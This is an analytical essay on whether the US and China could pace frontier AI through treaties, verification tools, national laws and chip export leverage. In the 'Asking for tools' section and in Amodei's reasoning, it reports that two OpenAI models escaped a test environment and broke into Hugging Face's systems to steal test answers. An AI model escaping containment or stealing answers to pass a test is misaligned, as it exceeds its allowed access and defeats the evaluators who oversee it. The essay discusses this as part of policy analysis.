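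The argument is sound only if both governments believe in the danger. Trump's stated wish to preserve American leadership seems to fit the prisoner's dilemma better. The two governments may also disagree about the danger. An American president who feared superintelligence might think that Xi did not, and would then want enough monitoring to deter a rival eager to cheat. Light verification is enough for a halt only if each side is convinced that the other is also afraid.

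A scientific assessment body could help by persuading both governments that the winner of the race might lose control of its AI. This would move them from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma, where weaker monitoring is enough.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic that a superintelligence project would be easy to find, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. Their optimism about finding a superintelligence project was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Companies are trying to automate AI research with models and chips much like those that serve their customers, so an inspector would have to find out what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

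### How ready is AI verification?

Most proposals check compute, because advanced AI requires it. Harack and colleagues add that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that governments could control where chips go or modify the chips themselves. But a country that knows where a rival's chips are still doesn't know what they are computing, and it can't reliably find out from outside the data centre.

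The most promising design that Harack and colleagues describe would work roughly as follows. Equipment in a data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that is tied to a particular piece of data but does not reveal it, and the rival receives this string. Later, the data centre's owner loads the original data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data matches the string and run the rival's secret tests on it. Both sides learn the results, and the computers then delete the data. The rival can therefore test the owner's model without seeing it or revealing the tests.

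No such system exists yet. It would also be hard to use one on AI that uses the internet while it works, because part of the computation would happen elsewhere. A cheat might hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like noise. The methods are at very different stages of development. The table draws on the Institute for Progress and on Harack and colleagues, who made the time estimates.

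| Method | What it would show | State of development | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and intelligence | Where large data centres are, and something of their power supply | In use | None |
| Confidential computing, a security feature of some leading AI chips | Which program ran, without exposing the data | On the market, but perhaps vulnerable to the best state hackers | Rapid rollout possible on some chips |
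| Devices attached to networks or other equipment around the chips | What data passed between machines, or what kind of work they were doing | Early prototypes | As little as several months of focused effort |
| Re-running a sample of the work | Whether the data centre did what its owner declared | Early prototypes | No estimate |
| A trusted AI inspector that wipes its memory afterwards | Whether anyone broke the agreement | Immature | No estimate |
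| New mechanisms built into chips | How each chip is used | Mostly at the design stage | Several years |

New chip features take so long partly because the world's data centres would have to replace their chips. The features are also hard to trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing could not be sure that an American chip contained only what its designers said. Simpler devices outside the chip can use older manufacturing methods, and China and the United States could make them together.

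In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. Their estimate allowed for developers splitting training among many small sites and for algorithms improving fast. A year later, that effort had hardly started. The Institute for Progress found that none of the four main kinds of verification technology was mature and that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on them.

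There is now some practical work on verification. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat. The team publishes its results, including its failures to find a secure method. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues brought Chinese and Western researchers together to compare approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They too say, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

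### Asking for tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Shortly before, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

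The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In the longer text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the reason given is that society may need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

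This is the institution-first view, though the statement proposes hardly any institution. The signatories treat the lack of tools as an obstacle to agreement, as someone in a prisoner's dilemma should. A company gives up little by supporting the statement, as was true of OpenAI's call in June for an agency. But more than a thousand people at rival companies agreed in public that they might need to be stopped together, which gives some political cover to a government that wanted to act.

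The tools they need depend on what "pacing" means. The Institute for Progress calls the word vague and proposes a conditional version, in which experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to serving customers. An inspector would then have to distinguish research from work for customers inside the same building. Amodo hopes to make it possible to check, among other things, that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. The institute warns that without such methods, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and pacing could become a pause.

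### The order of steps in "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed account of how an agreement and its verification might fit together. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the order of steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

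1. In the late 2020s, the American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China, and China agrees.
2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
3. They trace the existing chips through sales records and the size and power use of data centres. The authors expect them to find 98.5 per cent.
4. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install and check monitoring equipment.
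5. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same time and the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts.
6. For some years, AI systems at that level work on how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

In Plan A, the political agreement comes before the monitoring, and the monitoring comes before the shared ceiling, which gives some support to people who want an agreement first. But Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants for groups that are developing it. If nobody started until the president called Beijing, those years would fall during the emergency that prompted the call. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end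 of 2028. If work on the equipment began in December 2026, it would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

Money is not the main constraint. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what it was doing, and there would be no global regulator. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly although their governments distrusted each other. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact, which would be a kind of standing institution, though not one like the IAEA. MIRI's draft agreement would instead create a formal technical body to do the checking.

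China's motive to agree is less certain. Alexander thinks it would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing, and in the scenario companies in other countries do catch up. That answers Salib's objection, but it requires the United States to give up its lead. The group also wants AI companies to publish nearly everything about their research. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, argues that this would be very hard to achieve because it would destroy the companies' most valuable secrets. The essay predicts a more limited system of outside audits.

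Alexander assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could, and reports an estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to the scenario, such a project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success and would not be worth trying. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might join and cheat anyway, since the deal would slow the United States even if the secret project failed. That objection has some merit. A better algorithm could also make a small hidden cluster much more dangerous, and counting chips would not reveal the improvement.

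The agreement might also break down even if nobody cheats. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A treats an eventual breakdown as a serious risk. It proposes that governments destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapses, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one did. It is hard to imagine either government doing this if it thought the other might not.

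Kokotajlo puts the chance of anything like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers tentative proposals for doing so.

### An agency, or laboratories and money?

Most of the unfinished technical work needs engineers, chips and testers who try to break what the engineers build. The Institute for Progress wants a consortium of American government, industry and philanthropy to organise it. Hardware is a bottleneck, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The institute also proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters, sign mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else has cheated. None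 of this requires a treaty or an international agency. The institute thinks a philanthropist could set up the consortium without any government, though it would prefer government involvement, partly to get rival companies to cooperate.

It also cites Project Vela, the American research programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. Vela is a good precedent for national funding but a weaker one for verifying AI. Shock waves from a nuclear test cross borders, so the United States could detect them with instruments it had built and trusted. But much of the equipment for verifying AI would sit inside the rival's data centres. China would have to believe that an American device was not spying, and the United States would have to believe that China had not tampered with it.

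Laboratories in one country can't make the other country trust the verification devices they invent. Chinese and American engineers would need to examine the same designs and attack the same prototypes, as seismologists from both Cold War blocs ran trials together before the test-ban treaty. Shih and colleagues discuss this kind of mutually trusted research. The governments could begin this work through the AI dialogue they agreed to hold in September, which the Institute for Progress suggests using to prepare verification measures. Amodo says engineers also need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

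An agency becomes hard to avoid once the equipment is in use. Friedman points out that even a "trustless" system relies on inspectors, rules of evidence and someone to settle disputes. A neutral data centre would need a site, guards, and staff whom both governments accept. The United States and China could manage these through a joint commission, as the superpowers did for SALT I, but once other countries had to rely on the results, they would probably want a body of their own. Its founders could draft its rules while the engineers were still working, but could not finish them until the two governments had decided what its inspectors should look for.

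## Could national laws curb the race without a treaty?

One legislature governs all the leading American companies, so it could probably slow the race among them. National laws can do less about the race with China. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, superintelligence would probably be delayed by a few months to a few years. Neither country is known to have a law that limits how capable an AI may become. Leaders of American companies have called for a slowdown since September, but their calls have delayed very little so far.

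National law is attractive because it avoids most of the verification problem. A government can fine its own companies, inspect their data centres and question their staff under oath without a foreign power's consent. On the domestic-first view, it has enough reason to do so whatever its rivals do.

### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark made the full case in his October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He argued against a strategy that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined it. Tegmark thinks this would virtually guarantee that China raced too and that both sides cut corners on safety.

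Tegmark starts from the claim that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He would not believe a company that said it had a plan for control but was keeping it from competitors, because a company with such a plan would have every reason to publish it. If a competitor won the race, the company would be far better off if the winner had used the plan than if uncontrolled machines took over.

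Tegmark thinks no country would gain from building AGI it cannot control, so he wants governments to forbid it through ordinary safety standards, like those countries adopt for medicines and aircraft to protect their own people. Companies could go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, his term for controllable AI that helps with specific goals, but would have to hold off on AGI until they could give a numerical guarantee of its safety. Regulators already expect a jet engine's risk of failure to be below 0.0001 per cent per hour of use, and they set a similar annual limit on the risk of a reactor meltdown. For the most dangerous work, such as engineering viruses that could cause a pandemic, the rules cover development as well as sale. Tegmark puts uncontrollable AGI in the same class, so his standard would halt its development.

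Once the United States and China had each done this, they would gain by aligning their standards, since companies could then export more easily. They would also gain by "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world", because otherwise developers could move to countries with weak or corrupt governments.

The comparison with medicines explains why a country would regulate AI tools, but not why it would give up AGI while its rival kept going. An unsafe drug sold in China mostly harms people there, whereas an uncontrollable AI built in China could also kill Americans, and a controllable one could let China dominate them. If the United States halted alone, it would prevent only the disasters that American companies would have caused.

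Whether halting alone makes selfish sense therefore depends on how likely a builder is to lose control, and on how bad it would be for the rival to win. An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose that each country's project has the same chance, s, of staying under control, and that the two chances are independent. Losing control of either project is a catastrophe for both countries and counts as a loss of 1. If both projects stay under control, each country is equally likely to dominate, and Washington thinks Chinese domination half as bad as the catastrophe. The expected American losses are then

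both race: (1 − s²) + s² × ½ × ½ = 1 − ¾s²

the United States halts alone: (1 − s) + s × ½ = 1 − ½s.

Halting alone is better when s is below 2/3, meaning each project has more than a one-in-three chance of escaping control. That threshold would fall to about 5 per cent if Washington thought Chinese domination only a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, and rise to 82 per cent if it thought domination nine-tenths as bad.

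So two people could agree about the risk of losing control and still disagree about a halt. An early commenter on Tegmark's essay noticed this and guessed that Amodei fears permanent authoritarian rule more than he fears rogue machines. Tegmark replied that it would be crazy to launch AGI without the numerical bounds on risk that we demand for aircraft. That is a good argument against launching AGI, but it doesn't address what a government should do about a rival that launches it anyway.

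### Safety measures without a halt

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, asks much less of governments in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would keep advancing its AI but also reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, regardless of what the other did.

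The two governments would still talk, and might exchange ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. If a technique made models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Sheehan says, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises. Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation often shows whether the people on the other side have thought seriously about a risk, though that doesn't guarantee they will act. He opposes trading American chips for Chinese safety measures, because a government that regards safety as a concession will do it badly.

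This plan is much more likely than Tegmark's to survive if one country doesn't care about it, because a country that tests its models carefully gives up little of its lead. But it would not stop the race. Both countries could follow the plan in good faith and still build a machine that neither could control. Sheehan accepts that the plan may not be enough.

### How much time would an American halt buy?

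If one country halted alone, it would gain some time, and we can estimate roughly how much. Many people in American AI assume such a halt would be worthless. They reason that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports hearing this argument often, including from people who admit that they aren't experts on China.

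In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies would reach superintelligence in 24 months if they continued. If they stopped today, Chinese developers would have to close the seven-month gap and then make those 24 months of progress themselves.

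| Chinese speed after the American halt, compared with American speed now | Months until China matches today's best American models | Months until superintelligence | Delay from the halt, in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 7 | 31 | 7 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 41 | 17 |
| Half | 14 | 62 | 38 |

The shortest delay is probably too pessimistic, because China has far less compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it catalogued, and China about 15 per cent. The catalogue covered only a minority of the world's total and is now more than a year old. Taken at face value, these shares mean the United States has five times as much compute as China. If China's stock doubled every year while the American stock stayed the same, China would need about 28 months to catch up.

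Chinese developers also learn from American models, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a better one). After a halt, they would have no new American models to distil. But a Chinese company that automated its research could move faster than anyone does now. A delay of about a year and a half seems a reasonable guess, though an uncertain one.

The American halt would probably not last that long. After perhaps seven to fourteen months, Chinese models would catch up with the best American ones, and any president would face enormous pressure to let American companies resume. A halt by China alone would delay superintelligence even less, since American companies are ahead. So the United States is the only country that could delay superintelligence much by stopping first, and it also has the most to lose if its rival continues.

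Congress could do more about the race among American companies. Their leads over one another are much smaller than the lead they all hold over China, and if a law slowed them equally, none of them would lose its place.

### Amodei in January and in September

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) made the best-known objection to stopping. If every company in the democracies stopped, Amodei wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. He called even slowing AI substantially "fundamentally untenable". He thought the democracies could slow down slightly if they denied China chips and chipmaking equipment, then spent part of their lead on building AI more carefully. He expected this to work for a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips.

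By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of models could take over the entire internet.

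His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

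ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists several possible agreements for the third step, from easiest to hardest. Governments might ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They might agree to test models before release. The hardest agreement would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent.

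Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, but much less about stopping. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

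Amodei's own figures show why he can't leave China out. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk, though he says extra time would have been of little use in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from. American companies have typically led China by seven months, so they could take a year or two only if their lead grew or China slowed down as well. Amodei wants both. He asks Washington to tighten export controls while it seeks China's cooperation, but the controls have made that cooperation harder to get.

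### Do the two governments believe in the danger?

Tegmark's argument will persuade only governments that believe AGI would escape their control, and Trump has given little sign of believing this. Two days after Amodei's September essay, he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). He had just likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" describing things that would not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

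China's commerce ministry was scornful too, calling Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead over it, which is a fair description of the essay.

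The Chinese government's reaction may reflect its view of export controls more than its view of a slowdown. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, note that Sam Altman, Anthropic's executives and more than a thousand AI workers had said in June and July that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered those statements, but the government did not respond officially until Amodei combined the proposal with an attack on the Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most Chinese experts were sceptical of a slowdown, either because they doubted Amodei's motives or because they thought it impractical. Some influential experts said privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in pacing.

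Chinese companies may also care less than American ones about reaching superintelligence first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to shortages in the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities, which have led developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, China would give up less under a ban on superintelligence than Americans tend to assume, but fewer people in Beijing would see a need for the ban.

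So Tegmark's premise about what governments believe does not hold for Washington today, and it is at best uncertain whether it holds for Beijing. But it could become true quickly. Amodei, for example, took eight months to go from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to calling for one.

### What the laws and promises require

Most of the measures adopted so far tell developers what to disclose or test. The ones that would limit development are mostly proposals.

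| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Disclosure or restriction? | Has it slowed development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Signed into law | Disclosure | No sign of it |
| Main federal safety bill | Before Congress | Stricter oversight than Anthropic's draft, according to safety advocates | Not in force |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Not in force | Testing, with a narrow power to block a model | Not in force |
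| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Filed in November | Restriction, if it succeeds | Not so far |
| China's AI regulations | In force | Disclosure, testing and limits on products | Not dramatically |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Auditing | No sign of it |
| Calls for a slowdown by Altman and Elon Musk | Public statements | Neither | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Announced, voluntary | Restriction | Yes, by at least six weeks for one model |
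| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Under discussion | Restriction, if companies adopt them | Not in force |

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The RAISE Act is similar, and neither law applies to companies with annual revenue under $500 million. A company that published an alarming plan and followed it would be complying with SB 53, though public criticism might push it to adopt a safer one.

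In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company now supports both laws and a similar one in Illinois. He hopes that states will converge on the same rules and that Congress will then adopt them nationally. He also endorsed four more California bills, including one on accrediting independent assessors and one that would make companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders. As he describes them, none of the four limits how capable a model may be. Lehane wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but until they do, OpenAI will decide for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

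Congress has not passed a national law to curb the race. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy asked for compulsory testing and a power to block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress was more modest. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause on state laws.

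The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe could make the power to block nearly useless. Experts disagree about how dangerous the next model will be, and a judge who heard them disagree would probably let the company proceed. Tegmark's standard instead requires the developer to show that the model is safe.

In November Amodei proposed a broader law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and pacing. The last two would restrict development directly. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto such a bill.

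On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Of the American measures, only this lawsuit seeks something close to a halt. A judge may well be reluctant to decide such a large question under a consumer law, and an order against these five developers would not bind Chinese ones.

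China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, and Sheehan calls its rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. Companies must register and test their models and label AI-generated content. Companion chatbots face strict rules, and regulators are developing safeguards for AI agents. The early rules support half of Tegmark's argument, since China imposed them for its own reasons and did not wait for the United States. But they were meant to keep uncensored speech from weakening the state's control over information, and Sheehan finds that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation.

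### What the companies have promised

Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call within hours, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Sceptics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic has wavered on whether slowing down alone does any good.

American competition law is one obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but an agreement among competitors to delay their models is legally riskier, so Congress could help a slowdown just by permitting such agreements.

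The administration's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The document mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but said it was only a start.

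Two AI companies have announced slowdowns. In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, though people outside the company were using Astra by the autumn. At the end of November Anthropic said it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

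A 14-day wait would hardly matter at today's pace. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, 14 days adds about 8 per cent. The wait would matter much more if AI learned to build its own successor in a week. A company could then build 52 generations in a year with no wait, 17 with a 14-day wait between generations, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. So the rule is best understood as a way to slow very rapid AI self-improvement, which hasn't happened yet. Anthropic can shorten the wait at any time, and nobody else has to follow the rule.

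On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a stricter approach, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal would restrict development itself and, if companies and governments enforced it, would come close to a halt with conditions for resuming.

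The difficulty is how to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word (or part of a word) that might come next. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a text has two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and companies have used it for years.

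Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it any better at predicting text, so a company could obey the limit while its models grew more dangerous. Kaplan's objection seems right, and it applies to any single number that companies could learn to satisfy. Still, two competitors published comparable figures within a week, which is more than governments have achieved, and a regulator could require every company to do the same.

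None of this has yet slowed the field as a whole. On 20 November the evaluator METR reported that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Companies had begun developing many of the tested models before September, so METR's figures can't show whether the autumn's promises will work. A better test will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training the model it postponed.

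## Can pressure or reward keep new entrants out?

If the United States and China both stopped, others could continue. A new entrant is a state or company not yet at the frontier of AI that could try to reach it. Pressure can probably keep most new entrants away from the frontier for several years, because a handful of companies make nearly all the world's advanced AI chips. Pressure works poorly against those who start from a model someone else has published. Rewards may also help, though their record in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is mixed. Measures aimed at new entrants don't slow anyone already at the frontier.

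### Who could enter, and what would stop them

A government that wants its own frontier programme needs data centres full of chips that very few countries can make. Export controls on the chips, and on the machines that make them, therefore affect it directly. Sanctions hurt it if it depends on trade. Losing foreign customers matters less, since a government can fund a project that never sells anything.

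A company might instead move to a country with weak rules, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. The company can take its researchers, but many of its customers and investors will still be in the countries it left. Those countries can ban its services and forbid cloud providers to rent it computing power. A customer who can't buy a chip can often rent one, so chip controls can be evaded unless they also cover cloud services, as the latest American limits on China do.

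A developer can also start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. This takes far fewer chips than training a model from scratch. The developer may have nothing to sell and may be hard to identify, and governments can't use export controls to recall a file that thousands of people have copied. They would have to act before the weights are published, by targeting the company that decides whether to publish them.

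The table gives a rough judgement of how well each lever works.

| Lever | State with its own programme | Company that has moved | Developer using a released model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Strong, unless it has a large stock or its own factories | Strong, if they cover the new host country | Weak, because a small cluster may be enough |
| Conditions on cloud access | Strong, where cooperating countries control the cloud | Strong, if providers check who their customers are | Some effect on large jobs |
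| Market access | Weak | Strong while the company needs revenue | Weak if the developer sells nothing |
| Sanctions | Depends on how much it trades | Can reach owners and staff as well | Useful only once someone has identified the developer |

### Where the leverage comes from

Few companies make AI chips, according to an essay by the MIRI Technical Governance Team on countries that stay outside its draft agreement. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in only a couple of plants. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips and that the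 United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the whole supply chain.

Suppliers of AI chips are in a stronger position than nuclear exporters ever were. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments could also leave most of the chip trade alone, because state-of-the-art AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A country with a stockpile would still fall behind within a few years of being cut off, because new chips improve so quickly.

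The comparison with uranium is limited because, as O'Keefe points out, AI chips have many more harmless uses than the highly enriched uranium in bombs. A country can run ordinary nuclear power stations without highly enriched uranium, but without AI chips it may give up better hospitals and a growing economy. Denying a country chips is therefore a harsher penalty, and its government will try harder to escape it.

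China is trying to build every part of the supply chain itself, and the leverage will shrink if it succeeds. In November, Bessent guessed that China was probably many years behind, which suggests that the leverage still exists.

Leverage also depends on whether others trust the government that holds it. In its last days, the Biden administration wrote export rules for the whole world. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that this "AI diffusion rule" divided countries into three groups and covered both advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful models. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions. The Trump administration wanted something simpler and dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. A government deciding whether to abandon its own AI programme in return for American chips therefore has reason to doubt that the terms would last.

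### Chips in return for rules

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would turn export controls into a bargain. A state would first regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring them to assess the risks before a large training run. An International AI Agency would check that the state was regulating them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that passed. A state that failed could fix its rules and try again. The proposal is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

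The agreement would develop in stages. Companies would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from only six firms. Auditors would then check at random, and the last recorded owner would be responsible for any missing chips. Later chips could have built-in features that help enforce the rules. One would confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal, and another would slow or stop the chip unless a supplier kept renewing its permission. Members would begin to withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage.

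This plan is more practical than most, because each stage would be useful even if the next one never came. Belfield admits that it would encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and methods that need less computing. It would also divide the world into states that may build frontier AI and states that may not, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons, and big buyers of chips such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent that. Belfield replies that export controls already exist, and the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in.

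*Chips for Peace* has a similar penalty and a larger reward. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and coordinate their export controls. They would also share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, through cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, or cash. O'Keefe thinks the likely recipients should help write the terms from the start. Experts from a central organisation would inspect each member's regulation, and members would also review one another. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to chips.

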